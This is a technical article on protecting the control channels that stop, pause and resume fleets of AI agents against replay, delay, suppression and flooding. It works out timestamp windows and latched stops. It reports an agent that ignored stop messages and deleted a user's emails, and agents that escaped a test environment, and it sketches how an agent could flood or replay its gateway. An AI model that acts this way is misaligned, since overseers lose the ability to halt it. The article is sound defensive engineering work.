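# Replay protection and rate limiting for the channels that stop and override AI systems

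## Control channels to AI systems and how they are attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending mail, editing files, moving money or steering a robot, and ordinary software carries them out. The people who run such systems need a way to interrupt them, and they do this over a network when the agent is on a distant server or the robot is across a warehouse. The control channel is the path by which people or supervising software send commands to a running AI system, as distinct from the path that carries its tasks. These commands go to an override endpoint, the network address that accepts commands to stop, pause, limit or resume the system. The gateway is the server behind that address, which receives control messages, checks them and enforces them on the agents.

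Anyone who can reach or overhear a control channel can try to misuse it. An attacker who has recorded a genuine command can send it again later, and one who sends enough junk messages can keep a genuine command from getting through. Engineers faced both problems long before AI agents existed. Early remote car keys, for example, sent the same unlock code every time, so a thief could record the code and replay it to open the car. The standard defences are replay protection, which lets a receiver recognise an old message, and rate limiting, which caps how many messages a receiver will process. Both work by refusing messages, which creates an unusual risk on a control channel because they might refuse an emergency stop.

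### What travels on the channel

A stop command brings the system to its safe state. This does not always mean cutting the power, since a robot holding a heavy load may have to lower it first. A resume command lets a stopped system act again. Other commands pause the system, limit its spending, speed or the tools an agent may use, or change its configuration. The system sends acknowledgements back. Each command is a short message that typically includes the sender, the target agents, the requested action, an identifier, a timestamp and a cryptographic proof of origin.

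The running example is an invented operator with 2,000 AI agents behind three gateways. Human dispatchers and supervising programs together send 50 signed control messages a second. Every clock stays within 2 seconds of true time, and the network delivers each message within 6 seconds of its creation unless someone interferes. Fifty messages a second is 4.32 million a day, or an average of one per agent every 40 seconds. Nearly all of them would be routine, such as raising a spending limit or pausing a single agent. An order to stop the whole fleet might come twice a year, and it has to get through alongside the routine traffic.

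The channel can fail in two ways. A false stop is one that the agents obey although no authorised person intended it. A missed stop is a genuine one that a gateway refuses, the network loses or the agents obey too late.

### Why the stop belongs outside the model

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She wanted suggestions about what to delete or archive and had told it to confirm before acting, according to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*. The agent began deleting emails instead. Yue repeatedly sent stop messages from her phone, but they had no effect, and she finally ran to the Mac Mini that hosted the agent. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI-generated summary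 of the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds of emails.

Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the agent had done well on a small test inbox and that Yue believes the volume of the real one triggered compaction, in which agent software shortens the older part of a long conversation to make room for new text. Compaction could well have removed her instruction to confirm first. It is a weaker explanation for the failed stops, which were the newest text in the conversation. The software may have held them back until the current run of actions had finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. The difference hardly matters for the design of a stop, because she sent her stops as prompts, on the same path as the task, and a prompt takes effect only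 if the model reads it and acts on it.

This was one user's mishap, with no attacker involved, and Yue calls it a "rookie mistake" in 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. But the weakness is general because of how agents work. The software around the model sends it the conversation so far, and the model returns a proposed action. The software carries out that action using some credential over some network, then adds the result to the conversation for the next round. A typed stop enters this loop as another piece of text. A stop enforced from outside breaks the loop regardless of how the model interprets the situation. A gateway can kill the agent's process, refuse its calls to the model, withdraw its credentials or close its network connections.

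On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, because an agent or an attacker can get around them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also advised them to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, where necessary by restricting its network access and its communications with the model infrastructure.

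Running to the machine worked for Yue because there was only one machine and it was nearby. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, with no single plug to pull, so companies are experimenting with layers of defences. The operator of 2,000 agents has the same problem and must send the stop as a message, which the gateways need a way to verify as valid.

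### A valid signature does not prove freshness

Receivers usually authenticate messages cryptographically, in one of two common ways. The first uses a message authentication code (MAC), for which the sender and receiver share a secret key $K$. The sender computes a short tag, $t = \mathrm{MAC}(K, m)$, from the key and the message $m$, and sends both $m$ and $t$. The receiver recomputes the tag and checks that it matches. Someone without the key cannot produce a matching tag, and a tag made for one message will not match another that differs by even one character.

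A digital signature does the same job with two keys. The sender keeps a private key that makes signatures, and anyone may hold the matching public key that checks them. If all three gateways share a MAC key, an intruder on one of them can forge commands to the other two. If they hold only public keys, the intruder can still misuse the captured gateway but cannot sign anything as the operator.

Either way, a correct check establishes that a holder of the key made this message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not establish when. Suppose that after some maintenance an operator signs this:

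> Resume all agents. From: operator 7. Made at: 14:02:10.

The gateways check the signature on the 14:02 resume message and release the agents. An attacker keeps a copy of the message. At 14:30 several agents start sending customer records to an outside address, and the operator issues a latched stop, which halts the fleet until a separate, authorised resume clears it. At 14:31 the attacker sends an exact copy of the 14:02 message. Its signature is still valid, so gateways that check nothing else will accept it as the authorised resume and restart 2,000 agents.

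The reason is visible in the form of the check. Verification is a function of the public key, the message and the signature $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

Signature verification does not take the time of arrival as an input. A resume command that verifies at 14:02 will also verify at 14:31 and next March, for as long as the gateway trusts that key. At 14:31 the command lacks freshness, the property that a message was made recently. The message in this example includes a plain-text timestamp of when it was made, and the signature covers it. The signature protects the timestamp against rewriting, which is necessary, but the gateway must also compare the timestamp with a clock and refuse messages that are too old.

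Encrypting the connection gives only partial protection against replay. TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, encrypts and numbers the pieces of data within a connection and uses new keys for each connection. An eavesdropper therefore cannot read a command or replay the recorded bytes in another connection. TLS 1.3 has an optional mode that saves time by sending data in the very first packets, but this mode lacks full protection against replay, and a control channel should leave it off. TLS also protects data only between the two ends of the connection. In many installations the far end is a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming traffic, which forwards the command through proxies, message queues and logs. Anyone who can read one of these can copy the unencrypted signed resume command and send it over a new, valid TLS connection. Requiring a certificate from every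 client makes this harder, since the attacker then needs an accepted certificate as well as the recorded command.

### Replay, delay, suppression and flooding

In a replay attack, the attacker resends a recorded genuine message, unchanged, so that the receiver acts on it a second time. Replay is one of several attacks on a control channel, which differ mostly in the access the attacker needs.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed | Effect of a signature check |
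|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Sends a recorded genuine message again | A copy, from listening or from a log, and a connection to the endpoint | None; the signature is valid |
| Delay | Holds a genuine message back and releases it later | Control of a point on the path | None; the signature is valid |
| Suppression | Discards a genuine message | Control of a point on the path | None; the gateway has nothing to check |
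| Flooding | Sends so many messages that genuine ones arrive late or not at all | A network connection | Exposes forged messages, at a cost in computing time for each |
| Forgery | Writes new commands | A stolen key | None; the signature is valid |

An attacker who can delay messages can get past a gateway that checks only for repeats. Suppose the attacker controls a relay and intercepts the resume command of 14:02 before it reaches any gateway. The operator sees no response, assumes a glitch and signs another, which the attacker lets through. Everything now looks normal, but the attacker holds a genuine resume command that no gateway has seen. If the attacker sends it later, it will not be on any gateway's list of accepted messages, so a gateway can detect it only by checking its age.

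Checks on incoming messages cannot help against suppression, because the suppressed message never arrives. The operator can detect the loss only when an expected acknowledgement fails to come back. Acknowledgements need the same protection as commands, or an attacker who drops a stop command can hide this by replaying an earlier "all agents stopped" message. Even a perfect acknowledgement system only reveals that the command was lost. Stopping the agents requires either a second path that the attacker does not control or agents built to halt on their own when the channel goes quiet.

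Flooding is the cheapest attack of all, since it takes no recording, no key and no position on the path. Suppose the three gateways together can check 1,000 messages a second, twenty times their normal load, and an attacker sends 20,000. If the gateways drop the excess at random, each genuine message gets through with probability

$$\frac{1{,}000}{20{,}000 + 50} \approx 5\%.$$

An operator who sends a stop command only once during that flood will probably see it fail, so the attacker can suppress a message without being able to block any. The flood can also consist of recorded genuine messages, which pass every signature check, and a gateway without replay protection will obey them too. A replayed stop may only interrupt the agents, but a replayed resume can restart agents that somebody had judged unsafe.

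Replay protection cannot stop an attacker who has stolen a signing key. The attacker can sign a new message, with the current time and a new identifier, that is as fresh as a genuine one. The defenses are to guard the key, limit what each key may command, and revoke a stolen key quickly.

The attacker may also be the AI system under control. In July 2026, autonomous agents built on OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The agents did not replay control messages, but they did get past controls meant to contain them. The NCSC warned in August that agents can discover weaknesses in their own technical controls, Infosecurity Magazine reports. An agent that shares a network with its gateway has the access needed for a flooding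 attack, and one that can also read the gateway's logs has the access needed for a replay attack. The NCSC advises separating the agents' execution from the supporting infrastructure and from the servers that run the model, and there is as much reason to separate the control channel.

### What laws and official guidance require

Lawmakers and security agencies have begun to call for the ability to stop AI systems, but they have written very little about how the receiver of a stop order should check that it is genuine, and even less about how to check that it is recent.

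The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and to companies that offer these systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). It would probably not cover the operator of 2,000 agents in the running example. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it.

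Under the bill, the company carries out an emergency order itself, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, and the government holds no switch of its own. An order would therefore pass from the Secretary to the company and then from the company to its machines, and the bill has no provision on authentication or freshness for either step. It does require the company to confirm that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary to verify this by audit, telemetry or inspection. These checks address a missed stop after the fact but do nothing about a false one, and the penalties may make false stops more likely. Disobeying an order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day, and a petition for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so a company that receives a convincing forgery has strong reasons to comply before questioning it.

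The U.S. House of Representatives text includes sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down among the incidents that would trigger reporting and emergency powers, except in structured testing. The definition does not require the saboteur to be the AI system, so it seems to cover an outsider who floods an override endpoint during a lawful shutdown.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, has a broader objection to the bill. He told Reason that such rules create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet and then stop improving on (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). The bill partly supports his objection because it doesn't mention authentication, so a company could meet the capability requirement with an endpoint that obeys any recorded command replayed to it. The Secretary could close this gap in the detailed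 rules due within 90 days of enactment, or address it in the voluntary shutdown standards due within 180 days.

California is at an earlier stage. An executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026 gives state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, and an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models is among the ideas under review, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order itself does not require a shutoff. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that included a full-shutdown requirement. His office announced the expert panel on 23 September in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). The recommendations are still open, so the panel could take up the authentication of stop orders.

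Formal guidance will replace the NCSC's interim advice. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes the advice's demand that operators always be able to "pull the plug". Infosecurity Magazine reports that the advice also calls for giving each agent a distinct identity and short-lived credentials, to control what it may reach. The people and programs that send stop orders need distinct identities and short-lived credentials too, but neither account of the advice mentions this.

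Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the human overseer of a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Article 14 does not specify who may press the button or how to verify the origin of a remote stop command. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A replayed resume command fits that description, but the article does not prescribe a test for whether a command is fresh.

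## Sorting commands by what happens if they are repeated, delayed or lost

A gateway that applied the same checks to every control message would be too strict with stop commands or too lax with resume commands. The operator therefore starts by listing every command the channel carries and asking what happens if each one is repeated, delayed, lost or forged. The operator uses the answer about forgery to decide how closely to guard the key that signs each command.

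The table gives the answers to these questions for the fleet of 2,000 agents. An approval lets an agent take one particular action that needs a person's consent, such as a payment. A heartbeat is a short message that a supervising program sends at regular intervals. Agents halt by themselves if they stop receiving it.

| Command | Repeated | Delayed | Lost | Forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | No effect on stopped agents; a false stop if they have resumed | Agents keep acting in the meantime | Missed stop | False stop |
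| Pause | No effect on a paused agent; interrupts one that is back at work | Agent keeps acting in the meantime | Agent keeps acting | Interrupted work |
| Resume | Undoes any stop made since | May undo a later stop | Agents stay idle until someone sends another | Unsafe agents restart |
| Raise a limit | Raises it again, or brings back an old, higher limit | May override a later cut | Agent works under a tight limit | Agent gets more money, speed or access than anyone allowed |
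| Lower a limit | Lowers it again, or replaces a stricter limit set since | Agent keeps the higher limit in the meantime | Agent keeps the higher limit | Work slows or halts |
| Approve one action | Agent may pay twice | Agent acts after the facts have changed | Agent does not act | Agent does what nobody approved |
| Change configuration | Brings back old settings | May overwrite newer settings | Old settings stay, with any fault in them | Attacker controls whatever the settings control |
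| Heartbeat | Agents run on without a supervisor | Agents learn late that the supervisor has gone | Agents halt | Agents run on without a supervisor |

Loss and delay are most harmful when a command restricts the agents, such as a stop or a lower limit, while repetition and forgery are most harmful when it permits something. A heartbeat permits the agents to keep running for a few more seconds, although it looks like routine status traffic. An attacker who replays recorded heartbeats can keep the agents running after their supervising program has crashed, so heartbeats need replay protection just as resume commands do.

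Commands meant to protect people can also cause trouble when an attacker replays them. MITRE's *Missing Message Replay Protection*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, cites an incident in which attackers set off tornado sirens across Dallas, most likely by replaying a radio signal.

Commands can also be repeated without an attacker. A sender that receives no acknowledgement sends the command again, and if the network lost only the acknowledgement, the gateway gets the command twice. Losing one acknowledgement in a thousand would add 4,320 duplicates to the fleet's 4.32 million daily messages.

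### Idempotence and absolute commands

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out a second time changes nothing. If $x$ is the state of the system and $f$ is the command, then

$$f(f(x)) = f(x).$$

"Set the limit to 10" is an absolute command, meaning that it states the result instead of the change. It is therefore idempotent, and an attacker who replays it can only bring back a limit that somebody once authorised. "Raise the limit by 10" is not idempotent, because each copy adds another 10. Starting from a limit of 5, $n$ copies give $5 + 10n$, so an attacker who records the command once can replay it to push the limit as high as they like.

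Idempotence describes two copies in a row, though, and a replay usually arrives after other commands. If $g$ stands for whatever the system obeyed in between, the late copy is harmless only if

$$f(g(f(x))) = g(f(x)).$$

A repeated stop meets this condition as long as nobody has resumed the agents, because they are already stopped. A resume is also idempotent, since resuming running agents does nothing. But it fails the condition when $g$ is a stop, because the left-hand side leaves the fleet running and the right-hand side leaves it stopped. "Set the limit to 10" fails in the same way if somebody has since cut the limit to 3.

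One remedy is to include the expected state in the command. "Change the limit from 5 to 10" does nothing when the limit is 3, but it would work again if the limit returned to 5. Version numbers that only increase prevent this, because "replace settings version 41 with version 42" can succeed only once.

Approvals need this care most, because an agent's action may be impossible to undo. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts a request to a weather service, which a program can safely repeat, with a blockchain transaction, which is final. An approval should therefore specify the identifier, amount and recipient of one pending action, and the gateway should mark the approval as used before it releases the action. "Approve the next payment" would be a poor command even if the network never repeated, delayed or lost a message, because it doesn't specify which payment is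 approved.

### The latched stop

A stop needs a latch that only an authorised resume can clear, because ordinary software can otherwise undo the stop by accident. Many servers run a program that restarts any process that dies, and it will restart an agent that the gateway has killed as if the agent had crashed. The latch should therefore be in the gateway, which can refuse a restarted agent's calls to the model and to its tools.

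Makers of industrial machinery have long followed a similar rule, which ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* quotes from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Under this rule, resetting an emergency stop must only permit a restart and must not itself restart the machine. Likewise, a resume command should let an agent accept work again but should not restart the interrupted task, since that task may be the reason somebody stopped the agent.

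The latch must also survive a restart of the gateway. If the gateway keeps the stop only in memory and starts up in the running state, a power cut releases the agents, and anyone who can crash the gateway can release them too. Debian's *estop_latch* manual page describes a software latch for machine control that avoids this by starting in the state "Faulted". It leaves that state only when the reset signal changes from false to true, so a reset button jammed in the "on" position cannot clear the fault. RobotOpen, a protocol for hobbyist robots, also calls for the controller to be disabled at power-up.

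A gateway can write a stop command to disk before acknowledging it, and read that record when it starts. It then begins in the stopped state only if it finds a stop there or cannot read the record. Starting every gateway in the stopped state would also be safe, but every software update would then interrupt the fleet.

Each stop on that record should have its own identifier, and a resume should include the identifier of the stop it clears. Suppose one dispatcher stops the fleet over a billing error, and then a second dispatcher stops it over a data leak. When the first dispatcher fixes the billing error and sends a resume, the gateway should clear only the billing stop and keep the agents halted. A retry of a stop keeps the same identifier, so the gateway does not count it as another stop to clear.

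### A resume recorded on Monday

On Monday at 10:00 the operator stops the fleet for maintenance, and at 11:00 a dispatcher signs a resume command. An attacker who can read the gateway's logs copies the signed command. On Tuesday at 16:00 several agents begin sending out customer records, so the dispatcher issues a latched stop and the staff go home, planning to investigate in the morning. At 23:40 the attacker resends Monday's resume command.

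A gateway that checks only the signature clears the latch, and the leak continues until someone looks at a screen.

A gateway that also compares the timestamp with its clock finds that the resume is 36 hours and 40 minutes old. It refuses the message, keeps the stop and alerts the staff. A list of accepted identifiers would also catch the resume if the list still reached back to Monday. A third defence is to require each resume to name the stop it lifts. This one names the maintenance stop, not the stop now in force. This check also defeats an attacker who intercepted a resume on Monday before it reached any gateway.

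### Defaults when a check is inconclusive

Sometimes a gateway cannot complete its checks, for example because it has restarted and not yet confirmed the time, has lost its list of identifiers, or cannot reach the server that lists revoked keys. It still has to obey or refuse the command. An invalid signature is different because the gateway has completed the check and the command has failed it. Anyone on the network can produce an invalid signature.

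Let $p$ be the probability that the doubtful command is genuine and still wanted, $A$ the cost of obeying it wrongly and $B$ the cost of refusing it wrongly. Obeying has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)A < pB$, or

$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

Suppose a false stop costs the operator \$5,000 in lost work and a missed stop costs \$1 million. The gateway should obey a stop command if the chance that it is genuine is above about 0.5%. For a resume command, obeying wrongly costs the \$1 million, while refusing wrongly costs perhaps \$500 for the minutes it takes to sign another. The gateway should therefore obey a resume only if the chance that it is genuine is above 99.95%, and refuse any resume it has not finished checking.

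The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever a missed stop does far more harm than a false one. It does not hold for a system that has no safe state. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air does more harm than one that flies on for ten seconds, so its designers need to define the stop as a controlled landing before they make the drone act on doubtful stop commands.

The same reasoning gives a default for each command:

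| Command | In doubt | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or pause | Obey | Halts the agents, then asks the sender to confirm |
| Resume | Refuse | Keeps the stop and asks for a newly signed resume |
| Raise a limit | Refuse | Keeps the present limit |
| Lower a limit | Obey | Applies whichever is lower, the present limit or the requested one |
| Approve one action | Refuse | Leaves the action waiting |
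| Change configuration | Refuse | Keeps the present version |
| Heartbeat | Ignore | Lets the countdown to the automatic halt run on |

Lowering a limit needs the extra rule because the command's effect depends on the current limit. Replaying a recorded command to "lower the limit to 10" would raise the limit if it had since dropped to 3. If the gateway keeps the lower value whenever a command might be old, old copies can arrive in any order and any number without raising the limit.

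Configuration commands are harder to sort because one message may tighten some settings and loosen others. An operator can avoid this problem by using a separate command for urgent restrictions, such as withdrawing a tool.

### RCAN, a written example

RCAN, the Robot Communication and Autonomy Network, is an open specification for commanding robots. It is a small project, not a recognised standard. Craig Merry designs and maintains it and hopes to pass it to an independent foundation, according to RCAN's *The open protocol for AI-accountable robotics* (2026). In March, ContinuonAI expected the foundation to form in the second half of 2026 (*RCAN v2.1*, 2026).

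There is little sign that RCAN is used outside the project. Its *Implementations* page lists the OpenCastor robot software, the project's own two programming libraries, a Raspberry Pi robot called Bob and a system called ContinuonOS. The home page, *The Open Standard for Robot Safety*, counts one registered robot and warns that conformance is self-asserted and is not certification. RCAN's *SIL / PLe Safety Integrity Declarations* states that following the specification does not by itself make a system safety-rated. RCAN is worth reading because it has separate rules for stops and resumes, but it offers no evidence of how well those rules withstand attack.

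RCAN's *Message Type Reference* lists the 31 message types in version 1.5. They include COMMAND for actions, CONFIG for settings, HEARTBEAT, STATUS for reports from the robot, and SAFETY for stops, emergency stops and resumes. Each type has one of four priorities, and SAFETY messages have the highest and skip all queues. Grouping resumes with stops is questionable because only stops need to skip the queues.

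The delivery rules do separate them. RCAN's *Quality of Service* defines three levels:

- Level 0 sends a message once and expects no reply. Heartbeats and status reports use it.
- Level 1 repeats a message until an acknowledgement arrives, so the receiver may get duplicates. Resumes and configuration changes need at least this level.
- Level 2 adds a second exchange, in which the sender confirms that it has received the acknowledgement, and the receiver uses the identifier to avoid processing a duplicate. Emergency stops must use it.

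The robot halts as soon as an emergency stop arrives, without waiting for the second exchange. A resume gets the weaker level, even though a repeated resume is more dangerous than a repeated stop, because these levels deal mainly with loss. RCAN's *Replay Attack Prevention* protects against repetition. It requires a resume to have both a recent timestamp and an identifier the robot has not seen, and is more lenient with stops. The identifier matters even without an attacker. Suppose the acknowledgement of a resume is lost and somebody then stops the robot. Without the identifier check, the sender's automatic retry of the resume would set the robot moving again.

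RCAN's default timings suit a local network. The sender waits half a second for each acknowledgement and retries three times, so it gives up after about 2.7 seconds. In the fleet of 2,000 agents, a message may take 6 seconds to arrive and its acknowledgement another 6, so a sender with these defaults would report failure while its first stop command was still on the way. The operator should allow at least 12 seconds before declaring failure, but can keep resending the command during that time because extra copies have no effect on agents that have already stopped.

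RCAN requires a "local safety halt" when every retry of a SAFETY message fails. This helps if the sender is a robot or runs on one. If the sender is a person at a distant console, the robot receives nothing, so it needs a missing heartbeat to detect the problem.

RCAN's *Safety Conformance* page has such a rule for the AI software that drives the robot. If the software's heartbeat stops for 10 seconds (the default), the robot halts and stays halted until an operator sends an authenticated clear. The page requires the same explicit clear after any emergency stop. Under its rules, a robot with an unsynchronised clock accepts every emergency stop and takes other commands only from its owner on the same network. Accepting every stop matches the default for a doubtful stop, but the restriction on other commands still allows a resume from the owner's network, where an attacker may have recorded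 one.

Approvals also follow the default. RCAN's *Physical AI Safety. At the protocol layer* describes how an action that needs consent does not go ahead until a signed authorisation arrives. Configuration changes are less well protected. Each one carries a version number and a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals any alteration. But the eight validation steps never compare the new version number with the installed one, so an old configuration would pass them.

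RCAN's fleet stop shows why an operator should sort commands by effect rather than by message type. RCAN sends it as a FLEET_COMMAND, which has a lower priority and a lower minimum delivery level than an emergency stop for a single robot, even though a fleet stop can halt many robots.

### Which version 1.5 rules survive

The RCAN specification is now at version 3.2.2. Its *Message Format* and *Safety Invariants* sections keep some of the 1.5 rules and weaken or omit others.

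| Rule in version 1.5 | Current message and safety sections |
|---|---|
| Robots must reject repeated identifiers within a time window | Kept, but within a session |
| Robots must reject messages that are too old | Now a recommendation |
| Emergency stops must use delivery level 2 | Messages have no field for the level, though the acknowledgement and commit types remain |
| Stops and resumes have different replay rules | One set of rules covers all messages |
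| An emergency stop lasts until an explicit clear | No remote command may bypass the emergency-stop state, but the list of invariants has no explicit-clear rule |
| SAFETY messages skip queues | Kept; they also skip rate limits |

The safety section is labelled "v1.3", so it may never have been updated to include the later rules. It also contradicts itself. It requires a safe stop within one "latency budget" (a time set in the robot's configuration) of losing the network, but recommends a heartbeat timeout twice that long.

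With these changes, Monday's recorded resume command may arrive in a new session on Tuesday night, where the rule against repeated identifiers no longer covers it and robots don't have to check its age. The remaining protection is the login token in the message, which RCAN's *Authentication* section requires robots to validate before they act. If the token is still valid then, a robot that meets only the mandatory rules in these sections could obey the recording.

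The project's software still uses the older rules. RCAN's *SDK Compatibility Matrix* (2026) lists version 1.5 as "maintained" and, confusingly, 1.10 as "current". RCAN's Python library implements version 1.6 and includes the replay and delivery rules. An operator who buys or builds a system "compatible with RCAN" should therefore ask which version it follows and test whether it refuses an old resume command.

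## Setting a timestamp window and keeping clocks right

To refuse an old resume command, a gateway has to calculate the command's age. When the message arrives, the gateway subtracts the message's timestamp from the time on its own clock. The message passes if its timestamp falls within the acceptance window, which runs from $W$ seconds behind the gateway's clock to $F$ seconds ahead of it. An operator can calculate $W$ and $F$ from how long delivery takes and how wrong the clocks can be, though designers tend to choose round numbers.

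### Deriving W and F

Suppose a dispatcher's computer makes a message at true time $t$ and the message arrives $d$ seconds later. Let $e_s$ be the error of the sender's clock and $e_g$ the error of the gateway's clock, each positive if the clock is fast. The timestamp reads $t + e_s$, and the gateway's clock reads $t + d + e_g$ on arrival. The gateway therefore calculates the age as

$$a = (t + d + e_g) - (t + e_s) = d + (e_g - e_s).$$

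The age is the delivery delay plus the difference between the two clocks. If both clocks are wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel.

In the fleet of 2,000 agents, delivery takes between 0 and 6 seconds and each clock is at most 2 seconds off. A genuine message looks oldest when delivery takes the full 6 seconds, the sender's clock is 2 seconds slow and the gateway's is 2 seconds fast:

$$W = 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 \text{ seconds}.$$

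For example, a stop made at exactly 14:30:00 would have the timestamp 14:29:58 and arrive when the gateway's clock reads 14:30:08. In the opposite case, the message arrives almost at once, the sender's clock is fast and the gateway's is slow. The message then seems to come from the future, by up to

$$F = 2 + 2 = 4 \text{ seconds}.$$

These figures assume that the gateway reads its clock when the message arrives. If it reads the clock only when it takes the message off a queue, the time in the queue adds to the message's age, and a flood that lengthens the queue will make genuine stop commands look stale. Timestamps also need fractions of a second, because a sender that rounds down to the whole second can add almost a second to the apparent age, and $W$ would then have to be 11.

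The sender should re-sign each retry of a stop with the current time but keep the stop's identifier. If it resends the same bytes 5 seconds after the first attempt, they may look 15 seconds old on arrival, and the gateway will refuse them.

### Windows that are too narrow or too wide

The table shows how other values of $W$ would work in the fleet. The middle column is for a 4-second clock difference that makes messages look older, and the last column is for a 4-second difference that makes them look newer.

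| $W$ | Slowest delivery that still passes | Longest an attacker can hold a message back |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1 s | 9 s |
| 10 s | 6 s | 14 s |
| 30 s | 26 s | 34 s |
| 300 s | 296 s | 304 s |

A window of 5 seconds would probably pass every test on machines with accurate clocks, because few messages take that long. But a dispatcher with a slow clock who connects to a gateway with a fast one would have only one second for delivery. The gateway could repeatedly refuse this dispatcher's messages while colleagues noticed nothing wrong. Slow deliveries also tend to cluster when the network is congested or failing, and somebody may well need the stop then.

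With a narrow window, a stop can also halt some agents and leave others running. Suppose $W$ is 8 seconds and a stop takes 6 seconds to arrive from a sender whose clock is 2 seconds slow. A gateway with a correct clock calculates an age of 8 seconds and halts its agents. A gateway whose clock is 2 seconds fast calculates 10 seconds and rejects the stop, so its agents keep running.

If $F$ is zero, a gateway on a local network that delivers in 0.05 seconds will refuse every message from a sender whose clock is only 0.1 seconds ahead of the gateway's. Setting $F$ to zero is an easy mistake because a message with a future timestamp looks like an obvious fake.

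Some systems need a very narrow window. Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, use one of 0.4 seconds for commands to military unmanned vehicles. The two ends estimate the difference between their clocks when they connect, so the window doesn't have to allow for much clock error. But round trips on the tactical radios they tested took 839 to 968 milliseconds, which suggests a delay of 420 to 484 milliseconds each way, longer than the 400-millisecond window. Rebolo and colleagues still report minimal message loss, and the initial clock comparison may absorb some of the usual delay. An operator who used the same window on a slow link without that comparison could end up refusing nearly every command.

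If the window is too wide, an attacker can intercept a resume command, hold it back, and deliver it later. A list of accepted identifiers can't catch this, because the command has not been accepted before. If $W$ is 300 seconds, a resume command intercepted at 14:02 still passes at 14:06, even if the dispatcher stopped the agents at 14:05. With $W$ at 10 seconds, it would have expired by 14:02:14 at the latest.

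A resume command that names the stop it lifts would fail at 14:06 even with the wide window. A command to raise a limit lacks that protection unless it includes the expected state or a version number, so for many commands the window is the only defence against delay. The window also limits how many messages an attacker can replay if a gateway loses its list of identifiers. At 50 messages a second, an eavesdropper could replay about 500 recent messages with a 10-second window and about 15,000 with a 300-second one.

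### Windows in use

Kerberos, which many organisations use to log staff in to their servers, has relied on timestamps for decades. A client sends a ticket together with an "authenticator", an encrypted record of its name and the current time. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005) requires the server to refuse the authenticator if the client's and server's clocks differ by more than a set amount. *User-based Security Model (USM) for version 3 of the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMPv3)* (Blumenthal and Wijnen, 2002) specifies a similar check for SNMPv3, which is used to manage routers and other network equipment.

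Newer designs for AI agents use timestamps too. INK's *Replay Protection* sets rules for messages between agents. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that verifies who sent an instruction before an agent may use a tool.

| System | Window | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| Kerberos | Typically about 5 minutes either way | Reduces the records a server must keep to detect replays |
| SNMPv3 | 150 s either way at the managed device | Sets an upper limit on acceptable delivery delay |
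| RCAN 1.5 | 30 s by default, at most 10 s for SAFETY messages | Ends the life of a captured command; the shorter limit avoids confusion from badly delayed stops |
| INK | 5 minutes old, 30 s ahead | Allows for clock differences while limiting replay |
| aiAuthZ | 300 s by default | Limits the age of a message; a nonce catches copies inside the window |

The purpose given for Kerberos explains why a server needs some limit but not why it should be 5 minutes, and Neuman and colleagues let each server set its own. *Clock Skew*, a page in MIT's Kerberos manual, gives a different reason for the same default. The limit prevents intruders from setting their clocks back to keep using expired tickets, but that would justify a 1-minute limit just as well.

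The SNMPv3 definition is closer to the derivation above because it ties the window to delivery. Blumenthal and Wijnen claim only "limited replay protection" for it and warn that a receiver may not notice messages that arrive out of order within the window. Unusually for a security standard, they favour effective management over security when network stress brings the two into conflict. A generous window fits that priority, which the operator of a stop channel has good reason to share.

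The same derivation can be used to check an existing window. $F$ covers clock differences, so $W - F$ is the time left for delivery. For INK this is 270 seconds, which is very long for a message between two programs. INK justifies its 5-minute window by clock differences, but it allows only 30 seconds for fast clocks, and there is no reason to expect slow clocks to be ten times further off. The window could be much narrower unless INK's messages take minutes to arrive.

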